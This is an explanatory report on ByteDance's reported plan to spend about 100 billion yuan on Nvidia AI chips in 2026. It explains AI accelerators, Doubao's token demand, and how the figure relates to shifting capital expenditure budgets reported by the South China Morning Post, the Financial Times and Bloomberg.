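# ByteDance's reported plan to spend 100 billion yuan on Nvidia AI chips in 2026

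## What is ByteDance, and why does it need so many AI chips?

ByteDance is a private internet company based in Beijing. It owns Douyin, China's leading short-video app, and created TikTok, the version for the rest of the world. On 31 December 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion) on AI chips from the American company Nvidia in 2026, if Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China. Nvidia needs a US export licence for any such sale. In practice the buyer also needs the consent of the Chinese government, which wants to protect the country's own young chip industry.

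### The company and its money

Contrary Research lists the news app Toutiao, the video editor CapCut, the lifestyle network Lemon8 and the AI chatbot Doubao among ByteDance's other products. QuestMobile, a firm that measures app use, found that 1.26 billion of the 1.28 billion people on China's mobile internet used at least one of the company's apps in September 2026. Douyin alone had 1.03 billion users, according to 凤凰网's *红果免费短剧用户量达4.3亿，超越豆包成抖音集团第二大应用* (2026), a news report on the QuestMobile data.

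By December 2025 ByteDance had agreed to sell TikTok's US business to a new venture. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX would together hold about 45% of it, according to Stocktwits' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Reportedly Nears $50B Profit Milestone*. TikTok is still an important source of income for ByteDance. Revenue from outside China, most of it from TikTok, made up more than 30% of the group's total in the first half of 2026, according to 信報財經新聞's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* (2026).

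ByteDance is private and doesn't have to publish full accounts, so most figures for its profit come from unnamed people, and the figures differ. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) gives a profit of roughly $50 billion for 2025. 信報財經新聞 reports $42 billion for the same year, on revenue of about $200 billion. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports that net profit fell slightly to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose by around 30%.

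Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reported instead that net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025. Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin Group, ByteDance's Chinese arm, replied that the fall came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs. Li added in The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* that the 70% figure follows International Financial Reporting Standards, and that profit grew without those share-related items. Under these standards, a company whose valuation rises may have to book a loss on certain preferred shares, even though no cash leaves the business. So the larger profit figures probably describe the underlying business, while the 70% fall describes the formal accounts. This doesn't explain the gap between the $42 billion and $50 billion figures. On either figure, 100 billion yuan is about 30% of a year's profit, which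 is a very large purchase but one ByteDance could pay for.

Two parts of the company generate most of the new demand for chips. One is Doubao, which ByteDance launched in August 2023. Like ChatGPT, it answers questions, searches the web, and generates images and video, according to Fortune. The other is Volcano Engine, a cloud business that charges other companies to use ByteDance's AI models. It came late to China's cloud market and grew by relying on AI, according to KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*. Volcano Engine took in about 15 billion yuan in 2025 and has an internal target of more than 40 billion for 2026, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet LatePost. The 2025 figure is only about 1% of group revenue, and for now advertising and online shopping pay for the chips.

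### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. A model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. To produce an answer, the computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the results, and passes the sums to the model's next layer, where the process repeats. Most of the multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. An accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation at once, which suits this work far better than an ordinary processor's smaller number of powerful cores, designed to run varied instructions quickly.

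The size of the memory beside the processor, and the rate at which it delivers data, can matter more to a buyer than the chip's arithmetic speed. The arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for parameters to arrive from memory, and a chatbot writing a long answer has to fetch parameters again for each small piece of text.

The speed of the links between chips also matters. 陈 and 高 reported in August 2026 that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. If each parameter took one byte, the model would fill 5 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single accelerator. ByteDance would have to spread it over many chips, which would constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links were slow, much of the expensive hardware would often sit idle.

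Nvidia's best chips do well on all these counts, but its software is probably the hardest part to replace. Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing programs that run on its chips, since 2007, and a great deal of AI code relies on it and the libraries around it. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt and retest that code, and often tune it for months before it runs well, even if the new chips are just as fast on paper. ByteDance therefore has good reason to want Nvidia hardware for as long as it can get it, even though Chinese accelerators are on sale at home.

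### Recommending, training and answering

ByteDance used machine learning on a huge scale long before it had a chatbot. When someone opens Douyin, a recommendation model has a fraction of a second to estimate which of many candidate videos that person will watch to the end, like or buy something from. Similar models choose the advertisements. These models run constantly for a billion users and earn most of the company's money. ByteDance's apps share one infrastructure for recommendation, advertising and AI, according to Contrary Research, so the chips it buys aren't necessarily all for Doubao. The staff overlap too. Both people in charge of the proposed 5-trillion-parameter model came from the company's search, advertising and recommendation teams, according to 陈 and 高.

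Training means building a model from data. The model makes a prediction, the computer measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly, and this cycle repeats an enormous number of times. A large training run occupies thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months. The cost does not depend on how many people later use the model, but it recurs with each new generation, and new generations follow quickly.

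ByteDance also has some catching up to do. Its language model Seed 2.0 met a lukewarm response in February 2026, while the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and Moonshot moved ahead in programming. Partly in response, ByteDance is planning a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, about twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) or Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). The plan is at an early stage, and ByteDance may never release such a model; one person close to the team likened it to a gamble. But 陈 and 高 reported that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that ByteDance would put even more into AI.

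Inference means running a finished model to answer users. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the total rises with every request. Inference is also easier than training to move to weaker chips, because an operator can divide requests among many small groups of machines, whereas a training run needs all its chips to work in sync.

ByteDance spent heavily on chips and computing infrastructure for both training and inference in the second half of 2025, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Yang in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*. The article doesn't break down the spending, so the share that goes to each can only be guessed.

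### How fast demand has grown

The usual measure of inference is the token, the small unit in which a model handles data. In text a token is a word or a piece of a word. Models that generate pictures and video work in tokens as well, though a token of video and a token of text are hardly the same thing. ByteDance regularly announces how many tokens its Doubao models process in a day. (The name covers both the chatbot and the family of models behind it, which Volcano Engine also sells to other companies.)

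The table below combines counts from Fortune, CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026), and two Chinese reports on a June 2026 Volcano Engine conference: 李's *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍* (2026) and 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

| Month | Tokens a day, Doubao models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion | 李 |
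| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion | Fortune |
| September 2025 | more than 30 trillion | Fortune |
| March 2026 | more than 100 trillion | CnTechPost |
| June 2026 | more than 180 trillion | 证券时报 |

ByteDance often advertises the 1,500-fold rise since May 2024, but that multiple is so large largely because use started so low. The later rows are more useful, and show that use rose about fourteenfold between March 2025 and June 2026. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, said in June that there was no sign of a slowdown. China as a whole used more than 500 trillion tokens a day that month, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). If the two counts cover the same kinds of use, ByteDance's models handled over a third of the total.

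Part of the growth comes from the chatbot's audience. Doubao had 157 million monthly users, according to a Fortune profile with figures up to October 2025. QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026 put it at 382 million, against 167 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 130 million for DeepSeek, as 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026) reported. By September the number was 419 million, but that count also includes people who reach Doubao through mini-programs inside other apps, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

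Token use grew far more than the number of users, which rose perhaps two- or threefold. Heavier kinds of work account for much of the difference. People close to Volcano Engine told 陈 and 高 that more than half of the Doubao models' tokens come from Seedance, which generates video, and Seedream, which generates images. People did not keep spending more time with the app. In September 2026, the average user opened Doubao 72 times for a total of 132.5 minutes, and both figures had fallen by between 6% and 8% since the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网.

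Business customers are another source of demand. At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine had 100 corporate clients that had each used more than a trillion tokens. It had 140 by April 2026, according to China Daily, and 证券时报 reported more than 200 in June, apparently on an annual count. In August ByteDance added Doubao Work, a product for office tasks, which passed 8 million daily users within three months, according to *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026).

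Even so, ByteDance's own apps seem to have produced most of the load in 2025. Customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens that year, and Volcano Engine had 49.5% of this market, according to 证券时报. Its share works out to about 2.6 trillion tokens a day, while the Doubao models were already processing 12.7 trillion a day in March. The rest presumably came from Doubao and ByteDance's other products, many of which people use for free but which still need chips to run.

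ByteDance does not necessarily need fourteen times as many chips as it did in early 2025, because better software and more efficient models let each chip process more tokens, and a token from a small model takes much less computing power than one from a large model. But these gains have not been enough to meet ByteDance's demand. On 6 December 2026, a headline in 21世纪经济报道 still listed ByteDance first among AI developers short of computing power (*字节跳动、腾讯、阿里、Deepseek、智谱、Kimi，陷入算力饥渴*, 2026).

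### Capital expenditure, running costs and exchange rates

Reports on ByteDance's plans mostly give capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on lasting assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Running costs are ongoing expenses such as electricity, salaries and rent. If ByteDance bought chips for 100 billion yuan and wrote them off evenly over five years, the whole sum would count as capex in the year of purchase, but the company would deduct only 20 billion yuan a year from its profit. Rent for someone else's chips normally counts as a running cost, so a company can add a lot of computing power without changing its capex, and ByteDance does rent data centres abroad.

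Reports also give some figures in yuan and others in dollars. A dollar was worth about 7.0 yuan in December 2025 and about 6.9 by late March 2026, going by a conversion in CnTechPost, so 100 billion yuan was worth about $14.3 billion in December and $14.5 billion in March. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) converts a budget of 160 billion yuan to $23.1 billion in the text but rounds it to $23 billion in the headline. Differences of a few hundred million dollars between reports usually come from exchange rates or rounding, not from a change in ByteDance's plans.

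## What exactly was reported, and how firm was the figure?

The 100 billion yuan figure comes from a single article by Wency Chen in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. Chen linked the spending to growing demand for computing from ByteDance's apps, Volcano Engine and language models, according to *Sources*, an entry on the technology news aggregator Techmeme. Techmeme put the increase over 2025 at about 18%, which matches a rise from roughly 85 billion yuan.

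The American Bazaar, a US news site, summarised the article in more detail and kept two qualifications that some later versions dropped. The budget was "subject to change", and it depended on whether Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. (The summary also mentions a chip that ByteDance was designing itself.)

Chen's information came from "people familiar with the matter", according to de Sa-Mota (2026) in *AI Daily*, a digest of technology news. The Daily Star's *ByteDance plans $14 billion AI chip purchase from Nvidia* describes the sources the same way. The phrase is standard in business journalism and could cover an executive who approved the budget, an employee who saw a draft, or a supplier who heard about it. It doesn't show how many people spoke to Chen or whether any of them had seen a document.

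Reuters relayed the story the same day in a short item, *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026* (Rajan, 2025), adding that it "could not immediately verify" the report. Agencies often add this line when they repeat another outlet's exclusive. It means that Reuters had no confirmation of its own, not that it doubted the story. Neither the Reuters item nor the longer account in The American Bazaar includes comment from ByteDance or Nvidia.

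The condition about the H200 was also vague, because Nvidia needed permission from both the US and China. The Daily Star linked the condition to US export restrictions, while The Gentle Light, a small news site, wrote that the purchases depended on Beijing. Washington had already agreed in principle to license the chip, so by the end of December the greater doubt was about China, which had not yet approved any purchases.

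Chinese officials had recently met ByteDance and other companies to find out how many chips they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Judging only by the timing, a budget from those weeks may reflect what ByteDance hoped to buy as much as what it expected to receive. That is a reason not to treat the figure as a forecast.

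### How the claim changed in retelling

Other outlets soon made the plan sound firmer than it was. In January 2026, TokenRing wrote in *ByteDance Bets Big* (2026) that ByteDance had "reportedly committed" to the purchase. That wording suggests a binding promise to Nvidia, but the money was only a budget that ByteDance could still change. The American Bazaar mentioned the condition but still began by stating that ByteDance "will be spending" the money.

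The reports also differed on which chips the money would buy. Chen gave the figure for Nvidia chips and mentioned the H200 as a condition, while Tom's Hardware reported that ByteDance would spend the entire sum on H200s. A budget for Nvidia chips in general could also pay for other models, so dividing 100 billion yuan by the price of an H200 may greatly overestimate the number of H200s ByteDance would buy.

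Some reports did not assign the whole sum to Nvidia. The headline of *ByteDance plans US$14B Nvidia H200 chip purchase in 2026* (Yang and Chen), from the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, names only the H200, but the text describes spending on AI chips "primarily" from Nvidia. DigiBangla Tech's *ByteDance Plans $14.3bn AI Chip Investment in 2026* (2026) describes the 100 billion yuan as spending on AI chips of any make, and says a large part of it, but not all, depends on approval for the H200. On that reading, some of the money could go to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and Nvidia's share would be unknown.

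The 2025 figure is ambiguous too. Reuters gave it as "roughly 85 billion yuan in 2025", which could mean a budget or actual spending. The Daily Star wrote that ByteDance had allocated the money, and Tom's Hardware that it had spent it. If the money was only allocated, the 18% increase is from one plan to another, and the increase in actual spending could be quite different.

Summaries of the report differ on how powerful ByteDance's own chip is. The American Bazaar wrote that it matches Nvidia's H20, the weakened chip for the Chinese market. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, wrote that it matches the H200, which is one digit different in name but far more powerful.

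### Budgets, orders, licences and deliveries

Much of this confusion comes from treating a budget as a purchase. A plan can fail at any of the several steps between the two.

A budget is a company's internal decision about how much it intends to spend over a period. ByteDance can change its budget at any time without owing a supplier anything.

An order is a request to a supplier for a certain number of chips, usually at an agreed price, so it is firmer than a budget. It can still fall through. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta faced no export ban, but some of their large orders for Nvidia's Blackwell systems were cancelled or delayed because of overheating, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns the world's AI chips.

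An early order can also be much smaller than the total budget. In December 2025 ByteDance was planning a preliminary order of 20,000 H200s at around $20,000 each, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly to Boost 2026 AI Spend to $23B*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. That order would total about $400 million, less than 3% of 100 billion yuan.

An export licence is the US government's permission to send a controlled product to a named buyer, up to a certain quantity and under certain conditions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make the sale. During 2026 about ten Chinese companies had US approval to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, according to Reuters reporting cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*.

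A buyer can't gain any computing power from chips until they are delivered, and sometimes it can't use them even then. In November 2025 The Information reported that ByteDance had stockpiled Nvidia chips because it feared Washington would cut off supplies. Chinese regulators then blocked the company from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, which left it with chips it could not use.

By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The total doesn't show how much of the order was ByteDance's, what discount the buyers got or how many cards Nvidia delivered.

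### Earlier reports of ByteDance's chip spending

ByteDance does not publish its chip purchases, so the best test of the 2026 figure is how earlier reports turned out. The table lists the main figures. The 2023 figure comes from TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #ByteDance*, and the 2024 figure is an estimate by the research firm Omdia, reported by Fortune (2024). Chen's figure for 2025 can be compared with two earlier reports. The Information's report of December 2024 is covered in Tom's Hardware's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, and the Financial Times' report of January 2025 is covered in Republic World (2025).

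| Year | Figure | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | Spending on Nvidia processors | TechPowerUp |
| 2024 | about 230,000 chips | Estimated purchases of Nvidia's Hopper chips | Fortune |
| 2025 | up to $7 billion | Planned access to Nvidia chips outside China | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | 40 billion yuan | Planned purchases of AI chips in China, about 40% of them from Nvidia | Republic World |
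| 2025 | $6.8 billion | Planned investment abroad in training with Nvidia chips | Republic World |
| 2025 | roughly 85 billion yuan | Nvidia chips, planned or bought | Rajan |

The $7 billion figure changed in retelling, much as Chen's did a year later. The plan was to pay to use Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, but Pandaily's *The Vice President of Douyin Responds to ByteDance's Purchase of Nvidia Chips* described it as a plan to buy the chips, which would have made ByteDance one of the world's largest buyers.

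A ByteDance spokesperson called these early reports of Nvidia purchases inaccurate, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reported 7 billion plan for Nvidia chips* (2024). Douyin vice-president Li Liang also disputed the numbers and told the press that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had never been involved in buying computing power, Pandaily reported. After the Financial Times article of January 2025, a company representative again called the budget figures incorrect, according to Lv's *ByteDance Denies TikTok Owner Plans to Invest USD12 Billion in AI Infrastructure* (2025).

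Two days after that article, Reuters' *ByteDance plans $20 billion capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say* (2025) reported a much larger figure. It cited two people who said ByteDance had set aside more than 150 billion yuan for capital expenditure in 2025, much of it for AI. ByteDance called this information incorrect too, and did not elaborate.

Yet in December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had spent 150 billion yuan on AI infrastructure that year, according to TrendForce. This is close to the figure ByteDance had rejected in January. The match doesn't prove the earlier figure was right, since both reports rely on unnamed people, and Reuters counted all capital expenditure while the Financial Times counted AI infrastructure. But it suggests that a ByteDance denial is weak evidence against a figure, particularly when the company offers no other number. A denial can be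 narrowly accurate if one detail is wrong or the budget has since changed. For the same reason, the lack of a denial in December 2025 does little to confirm the 100 billion yuan figure.

The 85 billion yuan figure for 2025 is harder to reconcile with earlier reporting. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 40 billion yuan on chips in China, with 60% going to Chinese suppliers, which left about 16 billion for Nvidia. ByteDance also planned to spend $6.8 billion, then worth about 49 billion yuan, on training abroad. Even if all the overseas money went on Nvidia chips, the total would be about 65 billion yuan, 20 billion less than Chen's figure.

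Omdia's estimate for 2024 also implies a steep rise. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* points out that ByteDance's 230,000 chips were the weakened H800 and H20. Even at $20,000 each, the price the Financial Times later gave for the stronger H200, they would have cost about $4.6 billion, or 33 billion yuan. ByteDance would have had to spend more than two and a half times that in 2025.

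Such a jump is possible. The Information's sources said ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, and stockpiling would explain an unusually large bill. But TweakTown's *Chinese companies including TikTok owner ByteDance, purchase $16B worth of NVIDIA H20* reported that Chinese companies together had placed $16 billion of new H20 orders (the headline calls them purchases). The 85 billion yuan figure, about $12 billion, would equal three quarters of that total, even though ByteDance shared the orders with Alibaba, Tencent and others. The figure would be easier to believe if it included chips for use abroad.

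It would also mean that Nvidia received about 57% of the 150 billion yuan that ByteDance reportedly spent on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of capital expenditure at Microsoft and Meta reached about 30% in 2024. Nvidia's share at ByteDance could well be higher, because ByteDance rents many data centres and rent does not count as capital expenditure. But the gap is wide enough that the 85 billion yuan may include more than chips, or be a budget that ByteDance never fully spent.

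### How much weight the figure can bear

Even a public plan from a named company can be hard to check. In January 2024 Meta announced that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Omdia later estimated that Meta had bought about 224,000, roughly a third fewer, and Epoch AI notes that the company never confirmed whether it had met its goal. Errors in Omdia's estimate may explain some of the difference. There is no comparable count for ByteDance for 2025, because Epoch AI's estimates treat China's buyers as one group.

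The South China Morning Post's figure is reasonable evidence that, at the end of 2025, ByteDance wanted roughly $14 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The earlier reports were right, or nearly right, about the general scale of its spending, but much less reliable about how the money would be divided between suppliers and countries. The 100 billion yuan figure falls into the less reliable category because it is one supplier's share of a larger budget.

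The figure also went out of date quickly. In May 2026 the same newspaper reported that ByteDance had raised its total budget by at least a quarter and was giving a larger share to Chinese chips. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing had still not cleared imports of the H200, so more than four months into the year ByteDance lacked the access its Nvidia budget depended on. Later that month Bloomberg reported talks about total spending of as much as $70 billion, around three times what ByteDance had planned the previous December.

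Nvidia budgets have kept changing since then. In AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said on 2 December 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were already shifting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives because of new US restrictions.

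## How does 100 billion yuan fit into a budget of 160 billion?

The 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips was part of a larger investment plan. Nine days before that figure was reported, the Financial Times had reported a preliminary 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because spending 100 billion on Nvidia chips would leave too little for Chinese chips and for the buildings, power and networks that all the chips need. Most likely, only the 100 billion figure was based on ByteDance being able to buy H200s freely.

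### The Financial Times report

The newspaper reported on 22 December 2025 (23 December in Asia) that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2026, up from about 150 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. It cited two people familiar with the company's plans. Zhang and Xing, in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, reported that about half would go to advanced semiconductors and that the sum for AI processors was 85 billion yuan. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment. Shah (2025) noted in *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026* that Reuters could not verify this report either.

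Cryptopolitan's *ByteDance plans $23 billion AI spending in 2026* (2025) makes the chip budget look twice as large as it is. It mentions half the total budget for semiconductors, then adds that ByteDance "has also set aside" 85 billion yuan for AI processors. These can't be separate sums, because half of 160 billion is 80 billion, and adding 85 billion would exceed the total budget. The 85 billion is the more exact figure. It is 53% of the total, which also fits SiliconANGLE's "more than half".

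An increase from 150 to 160 billion yuan is only 7%, which is small for ByteDance. The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities estimated that the company invested about 80 billion yuan in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. On these figures, spending nearly doubled in 2025 but would barely grow in 2026, even though use of Doubao was still rising steeply.

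The 160 billion yuan budget looks like a cautious starting point. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether leading Chinese companies would get access to Nvidia's chips, and they said ByteDance was planning only a trial order of H200s. They said its capital expenditure in 2026 could rise significantly if it could buy more of them without restrictions.

The budget also leaves out the billions of dollars that ByteDance spends on leasing data centres abroad, as Cryptopolitan notes.

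### What the rest of the money buys

Spending 85 billion yuan on processors leaves 75 billion. Capacity's *ByteDance signals major AI infrastructure push with $23bn investment plan* (2025) mentions data centres as well as processors, but the reports do not break down the remainder. The proportion is not unusual, as Zheshang Securities had forecast a similar split for 2025, with 90 billion yuan for computing power and 70 billion for infrastructure out of a total of 160 billion.

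An accelerator needs a good deal of other equipment to work. It sits in a server with an ordinary processor, which prepares the data and assigns the work. The server also needs its own memory and storage, separate from the very fast memory that is built into an accelerator like the H200 and included in its price. Switches and optical cables connect the servers.

All of this needs a building with transformers, backup power and cooling. An H200 can draw about 700 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a hall with tens of thousands of them needs far more power and cooling than a hall of ordinary servers.

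Some of the 75 billion yuan may also pay for ordinary servers that store and send videos. The reports leave this unclear. Shah describes the whole 160 billion as money for AI infrastructure, whereas Zhang and Xing describe it as ByteDance's capital expenditure. ByteDance's video apps and AI models share the same infrastructure, so spending on one is hard to separate from spending on the other.

The share of the budget spent on chips can change from year to year. A data centre often takes more than a year to build, and the chips are installed near the end. ByteDance could therefore spend more on chips in 2026 by filling halls it had paid for in 2025, but it could not do so for long without building more.

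### Why the two figures do not match

Spending 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips would take 62.5% of a 160 billion budget. In the Financial Times' account, AI processors take 85 billion, or 53%. The gap is wider than those percentages suggest, because the 85 billion covers processors of every make, while the 100 billion, as Chen reported it in the South China Morning Post, covers only Nvidia's. The Nvidia purchase would leave 60 billion for everything else. The Financial Times' split allots 75 billion to items other than processors, so ByteDance would be 15 billion short even if it bought no Chinese chips.

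ByteDance could hardly avoid buying Chinese chips. By January 2025, Beijing had informally told technology companies to get at least 30% of their chips from Chinese suppliers, according to Mishra and Kaur's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips*. If the 100 billion yuan for Nvidia were 70% of ByteDance's chip spending, the Chinese share would cost another 43 billion. That would leave only 17 billion yuan for servers, networks, power and buildings, which is far too little. The guidance was informal and may not have applied to every purchase, but even a much smaller Chinese share would make the budget very tight.

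The simplest explanation is that the 85 billion yuan belongs to a plan without free access to Nvidia's H200 and the 100 billion to a plan with it. The Financial Times' sources said the budget would grow if ByteDance could buy H200s freely, and Chen's 100 billion yuan applied only if Nvidia could sell the chip in China. The total would then have to rise too, to 175 billion yuan if the 75 billion for other items stayed the same, or to about 188 billion if those items grew in proportion to the chips. Chinese processors would add to either figure.

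ByteDance may also have changed its plan in the nine days between the articles, since neither budget was final. But when the South China Morning Post reported a new increase in May 2026, Feng still measured it from 160 billion yuan, which the article described as a preliminary plan from late 2025. If ByteDance had formally adopted a larger total at the end of December, the newspaper would probably have measured the increase from that total.

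Overseas computing is a weaker explanation. Both The American Bazaar and The Daily Star describe the 100 billion yuan as part of ByteDance's capital spending on AI, which would not include rent for computing abroad. It would also be odd for ByteDance's purchases of chips for use abroad to depend on whether Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. ByteDance might have included some chips it planned to buy and install in other countries, but none of the accounts mentions this.

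The newspapers' sources may also have seen different drafts, or one of them may have used "Nvidia chips" loosely for AI chips in general. DigiBangla Tech described the 100 billion yuan as money for chips of any make. If the figure covers all AI chips, ByteDance would have 60 billion yuan left for everything else, which is tight but possible. The explanation based on the H200 condition could also be true, and the two together fit the numbers best. ByteDance would then spend about 85 billion yuan on all AI processors without free access to the H200, and about 100 billion with it. No source has confirmed this.

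### The 85 billion yuan that appears twice

The Financial Times gave 85 billion yuan as ByteDance's 2026 budget for all AI processors, while the South China Morning Post gave the same figure for its spending on Nvidia chips in 2025. This could be a coincidence, but it would be an odd one in two articles published so close together.

Someone may have attached the 2026 figure to the wrong year. If so, the roughly 18% increase Techmeme gave compares two versions of the 2026 plan and doesn't measure growth since 2025.

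The figure of 85 billion yuan may also be roughly right for both years but cover chips of every make. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported plans for that year that add up to about 89 billion yuan, counting both chips in China and training capacity abroad. Zheshang Securities forecast 90 billion for computing power in 2025. Both are near 85 billion, but only if the total includes the 24 billion yuan that ByteDance planned to spend with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon.

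This second explanation has more support, because it relies on figures from before the two December articles. It would also mean that ByteDance first planned to spend no more on processors in 2026 than in 2025, which makes sense if it did not know which chips it could get. The evidence is still weak, because ByteDance called the January 2025 figures incorrect, some of the money for training abroad may have been rent, and the broker's number was a forecast by outsiders. Under either explanation, the 85 billion yuan is a poor guide to what Nvidia earned from ByteDance in 2025.

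### How the total grew in 2026

The 160 billion yuan budget was in place for about four months. On 9 May 2026, Feng reported that ByteDance had raised its planned capital expenditure for the year to more than 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure, and one of them attributed the increase to the company's growing commitment to AI and the rising cost of memory chips. ByteDance was also giving Chinese chips a larger share of the budget.

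Of the two reasons, only a greater commitment to AI means more equipment. Higher memory prices raise the cost of the same equipment. If memory had made up a tenth of the original budget and its price had then doubled, that alone would have added 16 billion yuan, or two fifths of the 40 billion increase. The sources did not say how much of the increase came from prices, so a budget that grew by 25% may have bought considerably less than 25% more computing power.

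ByteDance was also building abroad. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* mentions a $25 billion project in Thailand and an additional data centre in Finland for $1.2 billion. The Thai project alone equals about five sixths of the new annual budget, so ByteDance will presumably spread the cost over several years.

On 27 May, 18 days after Feng's article, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing capital expenditure of as much as $70 billion for 2026. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives more detail: a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan, compared with about $25 billion spent in 2025, and perhaps $100 billion in 2027. It also describes ByteDance as having "committed" to more than $70 billion, whereas Bloomberg had reported only discussions of up to that amount.

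Feng's 200 billion yuan was a minimum for an existing plan, while Bloomberg's figure was a maximum for one that ByteDance was still considering, so ByteDance did not necessarily double its budget in less than three weeks. Bloomberg's totals may also include investment outside AI infrastructure, since its $25 billion for 2025 is about 175 billion yuan, more than the 150 billion that the Financial Times had reported for AI infrastructure alone.

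Some headlines in late May put the figure at $89 billion, which is almost certainly the same 70 billion US dollars converted to Singapore dollars. In September, 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese news report, converted a loan of 29.6 billion US dollars into 37.6 billion Singapore dollars. At that rate, 70 billion US dollars is 89 billion Singapore dollars.

The loan in that report was for ByteDance itself, which set out to borrow $20 billion and raised the amount to $29.6 billion after banks offered more than $30 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate, compared with 0.85 points on ByteDance's earlier offshore borrowing, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reports. ByteDance and the banks had not yet signed the agreement in early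 September. The money is for general corporate purposes, so ByteDance has not tied it to chips.

Still, the loan makes the $70 billion easier to believe. Bloomberg's sources expected much of the spending to come from the roughly $50 billion that ByteDance earned in 2025. That would leave at least $20 billion to fund from elsewhere, and the loan could more than cover it. ByteDance had also raised $6 billion by selling Moonton, a games company, according to 丁.

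鞭牛士 and 丁 both wrote in September, more than three months after Bloomberg's article, that ByteDance was still considering the $70 billion. 丁 repeated the possible $100 billion for 2027 and said it depended on good economic and business conditions. ByteDance itself told shareholders that it would increase its technology investment further in 2026, according to Yang, but did not give an amount.

The table shows how much of each total the original 100 billion yuan would take up. It converts the September figure at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rate in 丁's article.

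| Date of report | Total for 2026 | Status | Share that 100 billion yuan would make | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 160 billion yuan | Preliminary plan | 62.5% | Zhang and Xing |
| 9 May 2026 | more than 200 billion yuan | Raised plan | less than 50% | Feng |
| 27 May 2026 | 400 to 500 billion yuan | Under discussion | 20% to 25% | Asia Tech Review |
| 3 September 2026 | $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) | Still under consideration | about 21% | 鞭牛士 |

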